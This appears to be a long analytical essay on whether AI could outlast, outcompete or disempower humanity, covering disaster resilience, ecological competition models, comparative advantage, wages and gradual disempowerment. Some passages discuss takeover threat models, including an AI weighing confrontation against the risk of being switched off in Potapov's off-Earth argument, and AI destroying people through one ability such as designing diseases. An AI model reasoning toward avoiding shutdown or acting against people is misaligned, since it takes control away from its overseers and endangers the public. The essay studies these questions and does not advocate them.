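Hurricane Maria cut off power to all of Puerto Rico in September 2017, and repairs took about 11 months. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that the hurricane and its aftermath caused 2,975 extra deaths by the following February, roughly one for every 1,100 people. Outside help kept that number down. If grids and industry failed everywhere, farmers would lose fertiliser, pesticides, pumped water and fuel. García Martínez and colleagues cite estimates that yields would fall by 35% for rice and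 48% for maize, with wheat and soybeans in between. Many people would starve, especially in cities that could no longer bring in food, but farming would continue.

A data centre typically has enough diesel to run for a few days without grid power. Shutting down does it little harm. Magnetic tape can keep data for 30 years, although some flash drives may start to lose it after a year or so without power. Restarting is harder, because most large power stations need outside electricity to start. Grid operators therefore keep a few that can start on their own. An AI population would similarly need a group of robots with their own power supply that could restart the rest.

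### Heat and radiation

Humid heat is dangerous to people because sweat stops evaporating. The European heatwave of 2003 killed about 70,000 people, many of them old or ill. Chips tolerate much hotter air than people do, but their cooling systems may not. When London reached 40 °C in July 2022, cooling failures forced Google and Oracle to shut down equipment there. A single heatwave is unlikely to wipe out more than a small share of people or machines.

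Radiation doses are measured in grays, the energy absorbed per kilogram of material. A dose of about 1 gray can make a person vomit within hours, and about 4 grays kills roughly half of those who get no treatment. Ordinary chips usually fail somewhere between 50 and several hundred grays, and chips made for spacecraft can withstand more than 1,000. In February 2017, a robot inside a damaged reactor at Fukushima began to lose its camera picture after about two hours, at an estimated 650 sieverts an hour. For this kind of radiation, a sievert is about the same as a gray, so a person standing there would have received a probably fatal dose in under half a minute.

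Chips can also make mistakes at radiation doses far too small to hurt anyone. A single particle can flip a stored 0 to a 1. This is the most likely explanation for the 4,096 extra votes that a candidate received in the Belgian town of Schaerbeek in 2003, since flipping one binary digit can add exactly 4,096 to a stored number. Computers can detect and correct most such errors if their designers have planned for them.

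### Malicious software

Malicious software can spread among machines like a pandemic among people, but much faster. In June 2017 an attack called NotPetya wiped computers throughout the shipping company Maersk, including nearly all the servers that kept track of who could use its network. One copy of that information survived in Ghana, because a power cut had disconnected the server there before the attack. That copy helped Maersk reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in about ten days.

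People cannot catch a computer virus, though they can die when one disables a hospital or a water plant. After the cyberattack on Maersk, its staff could still think, travel and carry a hard drive. If AI systems did the repairs, such an attack might disable them as well.

The table below gives a rough judgement for each hazard. Self-sufficient machines do not exist, so the last column is the least certain.

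| Hazard | People | Today's machines | Self-sufficient machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Could lose most of the population | Stop if too few workers remain | No direct harm |
| Weak sunlight | Billions could starve, but some countries could feed themselves | Run only while people keep industry going | Less solar power; heavy damage if the cause is war or an impact |
| Geomagnetic storm | Little direct harm | Lose satellites and some transformers | Same damage, but robots could repair it |
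| Long grid failure | Many deaths, mostly in cities | Stop within days | Stop, unless some have their own power |
| Heat | Deaths among the old and ill | Cooling fails in places | Cooling fails in places |
| Radiation | About 4 grays kills half | Fail at 50 grays or more, with errors at low doses | Could use hardened chips |
| Malicious software | Indirect harm only | Many fail, and people repair them | Repair robots may fail too |

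Self-sufficient machines would probably do better than people in a pandemic or a long famine, and worse if the power grid or their software failed. An attacker who wanted machines to outlast people could choose a disaster that favored the machines, so they would not need to be superior in every environment.

### Five sites and one flaw

The usual protection against disasters is redundancy, which means having more copies or more equipment than normal conditions require. Suppose an AI population keeps complete copies of itself at five sites, and each has a 10% chance of being destroyed in some period. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all five is

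0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. Now suppose all five run the same software, which has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that destroys every site at once. The chance of total loss becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.01,

or about 1%, a thousand times higher. A sixth site would hardly help, because the flaw would destroy that one too.

A second design would help much more. If three sites use one design and two use another, and each design has an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance of losing everything falls to about one in 4,600. But a second design costs extra, and it helps only if it does not share the first one's flaw.

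On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. The computers crashed, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had already failed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Backup computers that had received the same update were no help.

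Recovery often meant that a technician had to go to each machine, start it in a special mode and delete one file. This was possible because the update could not affect the technicians themselves, and because less than 1% of the world's Windows computers had failed. An AI population of copies of one model would be more exposed, because a single bad update could stop the programs that run the data centres, the robots that repair them and the systems that would diagnose the fault.

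### Would a digital society be more stable?

Yamakawa (2024) argues in *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies* that a society of digital beings could last longer than one of organisms. The disasters he considers are mostly self-inflicted, above all resource exhaustion and war between the groups that control powerful technology. The paper shortens and revises the first half of his earlier work with Matsuo.

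Yamakawa's argument begins with communication. Animals can never be sure what a stranger intends, so they favour those who resemble them, and suspicion between groups can lead to war. Digital beings could exchange information reliably even if their designs were very different, so they would have less reason for suspicion. His plan still relies on shared designs and mostly dormant individuals. He pairs each weakness of organisms with a digital remedy in a large diagram of the kind engineers use to study failures.

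The diagram shows how the remedies might fit together, but not whether they would work. Reliable communication can carry lies as accurately as the truth, and two machines that understand each other perfectly may still compete for the same mine. Yamakawa writes that even in an advanced digital society "there is no guarantee" of avoiding extinction through environmental destruction or conflict. He claims that a *properly designed* society could avoid it, but he doesn't explain who would ensure the proper design.

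Yamakawa's proposals would have mixed effects on how well machines survived the disasters discussed above. A society of many different designs would be less likely to share a fatal flaw, and machines that were switched off and disconnected might escape an attack, as the server in Ghana did. However, Yamakawa also considers it wasteful for organisms to preserve their genes in huge numbers of living copies. Those copies provide redundancy, so if a virus kills 99% of a billion rabbits, ten million are left to breed. A society with a few active machines and a compact archive would use far less energy, but fewer machines would survive a disaster, and the archive could not restart itself.

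### Starting again from a few hundred people

Small groups of people have often survived without industry. About 74,000 years ago, humans in southern Africa lived through the eruption of Toba in Sumatra, one of the largest of the past two million years. Around 1300, Polynesian voyagers, probably a few hundred, settled New Zealand with stone tools and a few crops, several of which grew poorly in the colder climate. By the time James Cook arrived in 1769, their descendants numbered about 100,000.

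Even a badly run settlement can recover. In 1790 fewer than 30 people landed on Pitcairn, a remote Pacific island. They were mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* and the Polynesian men and women with them. Within eleven years violence and illness had killed all but one of the men. The women and children survived, and by 1856 the island had more than 190 inhabitants.

Other groups failed. The Norse settlements in Greenland disappeared in the 15th century after more than 400 years, while the Inuit, who were better equipped for the cold, remained. Survivors can also lose knowledge for a long time. Greece lost its writing system when its palace societies collapsed around 1200 BC, and adopted an alphabet only about four centuries later.

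This record is good evidence that humanity is hard to wipe out, but weaker evidence that it could rebuild an industrial society. No industrial society has ever had to start again from nothing. Most people today do not know how to farm or forage, and miners have already taken much of the coal and ore that was easiest to reach. But survivors would find refined metal throughout the ruined cities, and books that explain how to use it.

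If machines could rebuild their numbers after a disaster, they could do so much faster than people. A thousand people whose numbers grew by 1% a year would need about 1,600 years to reach 8 billion, while a thousand robots that doubled their numbers every year would need about 23 years. But the people could begin with land, water, seeds and simple tools, whereas the robots would need working mines, power stations and chip factories, or the means to build them. A few hundred people have been enough to found a lasting population, but nobody knows the smallest number of machines that could do the same.

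## Does a better competitor always drive out the other?

In Hans Moravec's forecast, ordinary competition is enough for machines to displace people, without a disaster, just as he thought northern mammals had displaced the marsupials of South America. The example is less clear-cut than he suggested, because more than 100 species of opossum, which are marsupials, still live in the Americas, and one has spread north into Canada. A better competitor often eliminates a weaker one, but sometimes both persist, and ecologists can say fairly precisely what determines the outcome.

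### Gause's experiments

The best-known evidence for competitive exclusion comes from experiments on single-celled animals. In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Russian biologist Georgy Gause describes growing *Paramecium caudatum* together with a smaller relative, *Paramecium aurelia*, on a diet of the same bacteria. He put 20 of each into a tube. Each day he gave them fresh liquid and food and removed a tenth of the animals to count them.

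Each species did well alone. In one set of conditions, *P. aurelia* levelled off at 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* at 64. When the two were kept together, both populations grew for about five days, until they were eating all the food that arrived. *P. caudatum* then declined and eventually disappeared. Neither species attacked the other. Gause's sampling removed the same share of both, but *P. aurelia* multiplied faster. Each day it replaced its own losses and also took some of the food that *P. caudatum* needed to recover.

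In Gause's experiments, which species competed better depended on the conditions. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster, while *P. aurelia* tolerated waste products better. In another of Gause's experiments, one species strongly suppressed a second in a thin oatmeal broth, but the second had the advantage in a denser broth with wild bacteria.

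According to the summary of the experiments in Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, *P. caudatum* died out alongside *P. aurelia* but persisted alongside a third relative, *Paramecium bursaria*, which fed mainly on yeast instead of bacteria. *P. aurelia* and *P. bursaria* could also live together, with *P. aurelia* feeding more on bacteria near the top of the tube and *P. bursaria* more on yeast at the bottom. Gause concluded in *The Principles of Biocoenology* (1936) that one species completely expels another only when both occupy the same niche.

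The mathematics of competition is less reassuring than his view, which implies that people would have little to fear from competing with machines that need no food or air.

### The competition equations

The standard model carries the names of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked on it in the 1920s and 1930s. In the form given by LibreTexts' *Interspecific (Two Species) Competition*, with AI as population 1 and humans as population 2, it is

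dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(K₁ − N₁ − α₁₂N₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(K₂ − N₂ − α₂₁N₁) / K₂

The symbols have these meanings:

- N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and dN/dt is how fast each one is changing.
- r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which each would grow if it were small and had no competitor.
- K₁ and K₂ are the *carrying capacities*, the sizes that each would reach alone.
- α₁₂ is how much of AI's room one unit of humans takes up, and α₂₁ is how much of humans' room one unit of AI takes up.

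The expression in brackets measures how much room a population has left. The population grows when the expression is positive and shrinks when it is negative.

"Room" covers more than space. Gause measured these coefficients in two kinds of yeast that poison themselves and each other with the alcohol they make. One unit of the slower-growing yeast held back the faster one as much as 3.15 units of the faster yeast's own cells did, largely because the slower yeast made more than twice as much alcohol. With more oxygen, the figure fell to 1.25. Pollution from machine industry would therefore count towards α₂₁, and cleaner technology could lower that coefficient.

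Suppose an environment can support 100 units of AI alone or 10 units of humans alone, and one unit of humans costs AI one unit of room. Suppose also that each unit of AI takes up 0.05 of a human unit's room. The populations stop changing when neither has any room left:

N₁ + N₂ = 100

0.05N₁ + N₂ = 10

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.95N₁ = 90, so AI settles at about 94.7 units and humans at about 5.3.

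LibreTexts' *Lotka Volterra formulation* gives a test of whether both populations will persist. Each must be able to grow from very low numbers while the other is at the size it would reach alone. A few humans among 100 units of AI would lose 5 of their 10 units of room, so they could still increase. A little AI could also increase, because 10 units of humans would take up only 10 of its 100 units of room.

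Now suppose each unit of AI takes up as much room as 0.2 human units. A hundred units of AI would then take up the room of 20 human units, twice as much as exists, so humans die out and AI grows to 100. The outcome changes at 0.1, where 100 units of AI would take up exactly the room that exists for humans.

AI is the stronger population in both cases, so its strength can't explain why humans survive in one and not in the other. The outcome depends on how much each unit of AI uses of the resources people need. The claim that superior AI must absorb or replace humanity leaves out coexistence, which occurs in the first case.

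Coexistence in this sense could still be a catastrophe. If 10 units of humans stand for today's 8 billion people, 5.3 units are about 4.2 billion. If each unit of AI took up 0.099 of a human unit's room, just below the turning point, only about 90 million people would remain. The equations also ignore chance. *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion* (Badali and Zilman, 2020) examines how random births and deaths can eliminate one population from a mixture that is stable under the equations, and how this depends on niche overlap.

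The growth rates r₁ and r₂ do not affect the final population sizes, so an AI population that doubled every month would end up no larger than one that doubled every decade. Growth rates do matter if something keeps killing members of both populations, as Gause's sampling did. Suppose disasters remove 1% of each population a year, and that with plenty of room people can grow by 2% a year and AI by 70%. The losses halve the number of people the environment could support, but reduce the number of AI units it could support by less than 2%. Even if each unit of AI took up only 0.05 of a human unit's room, about 60 million people would remain, compared with 4.2 billion without the disasters. People's slower recovery would therefore weaken their position even if disasters harmed machines just as much.

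### Chesson's condition

The ecologist Peter Chesson expressed the condition for coexistence in terms of two quantities, which Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, set out for the two-species case. In the symbols used above, *niche overlap* is

ρ = √(α₁₂ × α₂₁)

and the *fitness ratio* is

κ₁/κ₂ = (K₁/K₂) × √(α₂₁/α₁₂).

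"Fitness" here means strength as a competitor, which depends on how large a population can grow alone and how much room it takes from its rival. Both populations persist if

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ.

If the overlap is complete (ρ = 1), no fitness ratio satisfies the condition for coexistence, and even a 1% advantage eliminates the rival, a result called competitive exclusion. If ρ is 0.1, both populations will persist even when one is almost ten times as fit as the other.

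| | AI unit takes 0.05 | AI unit takes 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Niche overlap ρ | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Fitness ratio, AI to humans | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Highest ratio that allows coexistence | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Final size of AI population | 94.7 | 100 |
| Final size of human population | 5.3 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, humans die out even though the overlap is less than half. Gause's statement that exclusion happens only within the same niche is therefore too strong. A large enough difference in fitness can eliminate a population whose niche only partly overlaps its rival's, so people would not necessarily survive just because machines live differently.

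The table also shows that changing α₂₁ alone changed both the overlap and the fitness ratio. Song and colleagues warn that in models that represent the resources explicitly, a change that affects one of Chesson's quantities nearly always affects the other, so asking which of them was responsible can be misleading.

Differences in fitness can matter more than niche overlap in determining how strongly competitors coexist. In *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability*, a study of yeast and bacteria, fitness differences accounted for 48% of the variation in how strongly pairs of strains coexisted, compared with 8.5% for niche differences.

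To estimate the coefficients for AI and people, researchers would have to look at particular resources. Cui, Marsland and Mehta (2024), in *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*, derive them from a model in which populations consume shared resources. They also state competitive exclusion as a rule that the number of populations that can stably persist is at most the number of resources that limit them. In their model, a resource contributes more to competition if both populations use it heavily and less if it renews itself quickly. A data centre on good farmland would therefore raise α₂₁ more than a data centre in a desert would. Nobody has measured α₂₁ for AI, and it could change as machines switched energy sources.

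### What the equations leave out

The equations may overstate the risk to humanity. Unlike *Paramecium*, people can plan, so they can refuse to build a machine or can switch it off, and an AI population could agree to limit its growth. The equations may also understate the risk, because an AI population could attack people long before it ran out of room.

Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2026) apply models of strategy to people and AI in *Serious Games*. In the Hawk-Dove game, animals that always fight over a resource meet others that share it or retreat. Some restraint persists because fights can cause serious injury. In another game, two players who meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate. Both results are less comforting if one side is far stronger. An AI population that could win a fight with little harm to itself would have less reason to avoid one, and it might not expect to meet the loser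 again.

Law and ownership can also keep a stronger competitor out. According to Northern Arizona University's *Inter-specific Competition*, either population can win in this model, both can persist, or the winner can depend on the starting numbers. Suppose each unit of AI still takes up 0.2 of a human unit's room, but people defend their land and power stations so firmly that each human unit takes up 20 units of AI's room. Ten human units then take up 200 units, twice the room AI has, so a small AI population cannot grow. A large, established one could still eliminate the humans. People have the advantage of being here first, but they could lose it by letting the AI population grow for as long as it seemed useful.

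Ownership also lets people charge for land and energy instead of losing them, but how much this would protect people depends on what they can gain from trade.

AI systems might also have goals that include human welfare. In the worked example, if the room that each unit of AI takes is reduced from 0.2 to 0.05, humanity survives and the AI population shrinks from 100 to 94.7 units. A united AI population that cared even moderately about people might accept this loss of about 5%. But if the AI systems formed competing groups, any group that refused to make room could grow at the others' expense, so they would need a way to enforce restraint among themselves.

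For the present, the example's largest omission is AI's dependence on people. It assumes that AI could reach 100 units without any people, which today's AI could not. Suppose instead that each unit of humans can keep at most 20 units of AI running. Even if each unit of AI takes up 0.2 of a human unit's room, the populations settle at 40 units of AI and 2 of humans, because any further fall in human numbers would shrink the AI population too.

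While AI needs people, the relation is partly *mutualism*, in which each population benefits the other. People gain medicines, software and cheaper goods, and AI gains electricity and repairs. Once AI was self-sufficient, the limit of 20 would no longer apply, and humans would die out with the same figures.

Gause saw a similar change in his tubes. In the first days, *P. caudatum* grew slightly better with *P. aurelia* than alone, apparently because the two species together kept the bacteria at a better density. As food ran short, the presence of *P. aurelia* began to harm *P. caudatum*, although neither species had changed its behaviour.

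### Destruction without superiority

Gause distinguished the indirect struggle for shared food from the direct struggle, in which one species lives by destroying another. The competition equations describe only the indirect struggle. In a direct struggle, the attacker can be far inferior to its victim in most respects.

In 1977 people brought the rosy wolfsnail, a predator from the southeastern United States, to the Pacific island of Moorea to control another introduced snail that was damaging crops. The wolfsnail also ate the native tree snails. Within about ten years, all seven of Moorea's *Partula* tree snail species had disappeared from the wild. Across the Society Islands, the group that includes Moorea and Tahiti, only five of 61 native tree snail species survived in the wild.

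The American chestnut was one of the most common trees in the forests of the eastern United States until a fungus arrived from Asia. Foresters noticed the disease in New York in 1904, and within about 50 years it had killed between 3 and 4 billion trees. Many of the roots are still alive and send up new shoots, but the fungus usually kills these before they can produce seeds. If humanity survived only as a remnant like this, it would count as having been replaced.

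The snail and the fungus each had one ability against which their victims had no defence, because the victims had not evolved alongside them. Asian chestnuts evolved alongside the fungus and are much more resistant to it. Neither the snail nor the fungus was superior in every way. An AI population could similarly destroy humanity through one ability, such as designing diseases, while remaining worse than people at many other things.

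These cases also qualify the philosopher Maarten Boudry's point that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey. A predator or parasite that depends on one species becomes rare as that species does, which gives the survivors a chance to recover. The wolfsnail could eat other snails, and the chestnut fungus can live on oaks, so neither disappeared when its victims became scarce. AI that still needed people would be like a parasite with only one host, but self-sufficient AI could survive even if people died out.

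The comparison understates people's ability to defend themselves. Unlike chestnuts, people can close a port or breed resistant seedlings, and they can notice a threat and respond within days if it does not move faster than they do.

### Living apart

Competitors can also persist by using different places. *A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species* describes two wildflowers that both occur in the same remnants of oak savanna, even though one excludes the other locally. In Gause's tubes, competition pushed each species towards the part of the tube where it fed best.

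The best place for machines might not be on Earth. In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, Potapov (2026) argues that debates about AI takeover tend to assume that Earth is the only place worth controlling. He starts from a model in which an AI system can either obey people and accept some risk of being switched off at every step, or accept the losses of a confrontation that ends the risk. He adds a third option, cooperating with people while building an industry off Earth.

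As in earlier plans for the Moon, the new industry would import precision parts from Earth at first and gradually make more of its own. Potapov uses Mars as his example because it has carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, many metals and probably nuclear fuel. He thinks the project could take from a few decades to a century.

The AI system would benefit from cooperating with people early on because a fight would cut off the parts it still needed. As its chips and power supply moved away from Earth, people would become less able to switch it off and so less of a threat to it. Without assuming that the system is kind, Potapov argues that it would not turn on people once it was independent, because it would no longer need the Earth's resources or have to escape human control.

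Potapov identifies an option that many accounts of AI takeover leave out, but his argument is qualitative, and he does not calculate how often cooperation would be the better choice. He acknowledges that people might be unable to make a convincing promise of lasting cooperation, and that the AI might be unable to prove it would not seize power. The plan would also begin on Earth, where the machines would compete with people for energy and materials until enough of their industry had left.

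A further objection is that separation might not last, because machines that kept expanding could eventually come back into contact with people. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, and the Sun gives off roughly 19 trillion times as much. A machine industry that started at humanity's present power use and doubled every year would need the Sun's entire output after about 44 years. If it doubled every ten years, it would take about 440 years. Even if no machines had returned to Earth, their solar collectors could by then surround the Sun and leave the planet in the dark.

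The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so the machines could leave it that share and still have almost all of the light. But the share's small size would protect people only if some of the machines aimed to spare the Earth and could stop the others from taking its light.

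## Would trade protect people from AI that is better at everything?

Machines that stayed on Earth might leave people alone because the machines or their owners could profit from trading with them. Economists have known since David Ricardo's work of 1817 that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. They call this principle *comparative advantage*, and optimists about AI often rely on it.

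### Reports and meals

Suppose an AI unit can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals an hour, and a person can write one report or cook one meal. The AI gives up five reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in cooking, despite being 20 times slower at it.

If they trade at 3 reports a meal, the person cooks for an hour and gets 3 reports instead of 1. The AI's owner gets a meal for 3 reports instead of 5. Any rate between 1 and 5 reports a meal leaves both better off.

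*AGI will not make labor worthless* makes the same point about highly skilled workers, who might be excellent on an assembly line but would have to give up teaching at a university to work there. Unlike a professor, however, an AI model can be copied, so a company can run one copy for each job.

Ricardo's argument still holds if AI is cheap to copy. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, notes that when one trading partner is very large, it makes both goods and its costs set the price. If AI is plentiful, a meal would therefore sell for about 5 reports, the best price the person could get. But 5 reports would also be the most a person could earn in an hour, and whether anyone could live on that depends on what 5 reports will buy.

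### When food costs more than a day's pay

The example leaves out the ingredients, which take land and energy to produce. Suppose a person earns 50 reports for a ten-hour day and needs 30 of them to buy food. If demand from machines triples the price of food, the same food costs 90 reports. The person still has a comparative advantage in cooking and still gains from every sale, but their pay is now below *subsistence*, the least a worker can survive on.

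Machines could raise the price of food by competing for land. About 1,000 square metres of good farmland can feed one person on a mostly plant diet. Solar panels on the same plot would supply an average of about 44 kilowatts, enough to run 44 AI units if each used one kilowatt. Together, the units would make about 105,600 reports a day. Even if 99.9% of those reports went towards chips, panels and upkeep, the landowner would keep about 106 a day, more than twice the person's daily pay.

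Nobody would pay that much for farmland while cheaper sites were available. The price of a median US house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana (Trammell and Patel, 2025, *Capital in the 22nd Century*). An AI population would have to grow enormously before land was scarce everywhere, but an industry that doubled every year could grow that much within a few decades.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, puts the argument in a standard economic formula:

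Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is *capital* such as machinery and buildings, and W is land. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour, which is a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ. AI that can do every job counts as labour, so copying it increases L. The table uses illustrative values of 0.6 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.1 for c.

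| Change from today | Wage compared with today |
|---|---|
| 100 times the labour | 16% |
| 100 times the labour and capital | 63% |
| 100 times the labour, capital and land | 100% |
| 100 times the labour and capital, technology twice as good | 126% |
| A million times the labour and capital, technology twice as good | 50% |

Better technology can keep wages rising for a long time, but Barnett argues that it can't do so forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, adding more AI to a fixed amount of land pushes wages down.

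In an economy without AI, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers die, labour becomes scarce and pay recovers. AI removes that floor because it can keep working for whatever covers its energy and hardware. Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence by 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. The formula shows how this could happen, but those dates do not come from it.

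### What happened to working horses

*On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people with horses, which lost most of their work to engines. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses were as strong as before and still had a comparative advantage in some jobs. But at the peak, their feed took up about a quarter of the country's cropland, and once farmers had tractors, that land was worth more for growing other things than the horses' work was worth. Farmers bred fewer horses and sold many for slaughter. People still keep horses, mostly for pleasure. Comparative advantage did not guarantee that every horse would have a job or that its work would be worth as much as its feed.

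The comparison fails because people, unlike horses, own land and shares in AI companies and can vote for laws that protect farmland or tax machines. Customers may also care who does the work. The economist Alex Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people wanted only the result of a horse's labour, whereas a human can be part of what the customer is paying for. What happened to horses is a better guide to what could happen to people who have no political power and only their labour to sell.

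### Wages before and after full automation

Restrepo reaches a more hopeful conclusion than Barnett. In his model, AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing, so AI eventually takes on every task that would otherwise hold back growth. People may still work, but nobody earns more than it would cost to replace them with computing. This cap on pay is a more general form of the five-report limit.

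Total wages in this model are nevertheless higher than before AI. Restrepo asks what would happen if some workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as before. They would produce as much as they used to, so a competitive economy that uses its resources efficiently must already be paying them at least that much. He acknowledges that the proof fails if the zone needs land or another scarce resource that the AI economy also wants. He can then show only that the combined income of workers and the owners of such resources would rise, so a worker who owns no land could still be worse off.

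Restrepo and Barnett therefore disagree mainly about how soon scarce resources would matter. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, which would delay the problem.

Even if wages rise, labour's *share* of income can fall to almost nothing. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the economy's computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴. If pay were proportional to computing power, the wages of 8 billion people would be less than one part in 10²⁶ of all income.

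Models of partial automation are mostly reassuring about wages. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would raise average wages but reduce labour's share of income, and some workers could lose. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that wages fall only if firms can substitute AI for workers more easily than existing estimates suggest. Those estimates of substitution are a poor guide to AI that can do every job, because no such AI existed when economists made them.

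*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) adds that work produces data that AI can learn from. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the economy needs more of the tasks that people still do, but doing them generates the data that lets AI take them over, so wages stagnate. If tasks are easy enough to substitute for one another, wages can grow without limit.

Wages can also rise for years and then collapse. In the *AGI Scenarios* model, they stay high until automation passes a threshold, which can happen before machines take over every task. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes a final stage in which the tasks that need people shrink towards zero while better technology makes the remaining human work more valuable. Labour income collapses if the tasks shrink faster than the value of the remaining work rises. Two centuries of rising wages are therefore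 weak evidence about what would happen after full automation.

### Living on property or taxes

People could live well without wages if they owned enough of what replaced them. A person who owned the 1,000-square-metre plot could rent it out for 106 reports a day and buy food for 90. That person would get richer from the same land scarcity that ruins people without land.

But property is very unevenly distributed. Trammell and Patel report that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% held no shares in 2022. They measure inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all. It is now 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. After full automation, the US figure might be around 0.95, even if everyone then saved at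 the same rate and earned the same return. Trammell and Patel think a steep worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that labour's share of income falls to zero only if machines can replace people perfectly in every task or capital keeps growing without limit. Unlimited growth is hard to sustain because rapid progress soon makes last year's chips obsolete, and investors need higher returns to make up for the loss. He argues that while people still work, a tax on capital would discourage investment and leave workers with less equipment and lower pay.

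This is a good reason not to introduce the tax too early, but the price of food could exceed workers' wages while labour still earned a measurable share of income. After full automation, welfare would be easy to fund. If the economy grew a hundredfold, a 1% tax would raise as much as the whole economy produces today. Getting the people or machines in control to pay the tax would be harder, which was also the weakness in Hans Moravec's plan for a pension funded by robot companies.

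### Work that customers want a person to do

Demand for human company could keep some people in work. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to move towards a "relational sector" of teachers, nurses, artists, waiters and others whose presence is part of what customers value. Something similar happened when machines made food cheap. The share of American workers in farming fell from about 40% in 1900 to less than 2% today, and most of the workers no longer needed on farms found other jobs.

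Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints. Bidders valued a print made by a human 44% more if it was the only copy, but one made by AI only 21% more, apparently because they assumed that AI could always make another. Imas doesn't claim that labour's share of income will hold steady, and he thinks the argument applies better to rich countries than to poor ones that export manufactured goods.

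Philip Trammell told Patel that people could spend the money on new products instead. A Mongolian economist of 1400 would have been wrong to predict that people with plenty of horses, yurts and yogurt would spend the rest of their income on singers, because people invented many other things to buy and singers' share of spending stayed tiny.

Patel also pointed out that people would spend part of their income on machine-made goods, while machines wouldn't want to buy coffee from a human barista. Suppose a town without property or welfare spends 40% of its income on such goods. Of every $1,000 its people pay one another, $600 is still circulating after one round of spending and about $6 after ten. Human services can support the town only if money comes back in, so this reply also depends on ownership or redistribution.

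### Gradual disempowerment

Property and welfare depend on governments that enforce the rules. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people. As machines take over the work, that dependence disappears, and people could lose control of their own society without any AI seizing power.

Governments funded mainly by oil depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A government funded by AI companies would be in a similar position. It would also have less reason to pay for schools, which states expanded partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers.

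Soldiers also matter because they can refuse to fire on a crowd. A ruler with an army of machines would not have to worry about that, and AI surveillance could stop a protest before it started.

None of this requires AI to be superior in every way. People could remain better than AI at hundreds of things without being needed by anyone in power. A drone can guard a palace without being able to raise a child, and taxes on automated factories can pay for the drone even if people still do all the nursing.

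In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably in a growing economy but have less and less say in what it produces. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, as robot industries do in Moravec's free market. Welfare payments could replace lost wages, but people would then rely more on a state that had less need of them.

### Two states run by AI

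Even if a government wanted to look after its people, competition with other states could make that dangerous. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* describes two hypothetical states run by AI, where humans no longer contribute much to the economy. One focuses on its people's pleasure. The other spends less on people and more on resources and technology, so it grows more powerful. It might conquer the first state and eventually get rid of its own people as well.

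Suppose the generous state's economy grows by 5% a year and its rival's by 7%. If the two economies start at the same size, the rival's will be 2.6 times as large after 50 years and 6.6 times as large after 100.

The gap might not keep widening like that, because a fixed standard of living becomes cheaper relative to a growing economy. If comfort for everyone costs 20% of the generous state's output today, it would cost about 0.15% after a century of 5% annual growth. The rival would then gain almost nothing from neglecting its people. But this holds only for things that growth makes cheaper. If people need land that could otherwise be used for AI, the cost of supporting them may rise with the economy. The generous state also has to survive the early decades, perhaps with the help of allies or nuclear weapons.

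Scientific American advises people to try to stay economically useful. That would be hard to arrange by law, because a state that paid people to do work that machines could do more cheaply would face the same disadvantage as the generous state.

### Who would lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, objects that AI systems do not own property by default, so the income from automation would go to human owners, who could use AI advisers to invest it. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among copies could drive wages down to running costs, and governments could tax the rest. It therefore considers well-behaved AI leaving everyone powerless much less likely than a few people gaining extreme power or AI having harmful aims. The leaders of a few countries and companies would have strong reason to prevent their own downfall, and there would be few enough of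 them to reach an agreement.

This is a strong objection to the claim that *all* humans would lose power, but most people would still depend on the goodwill of a few owners.

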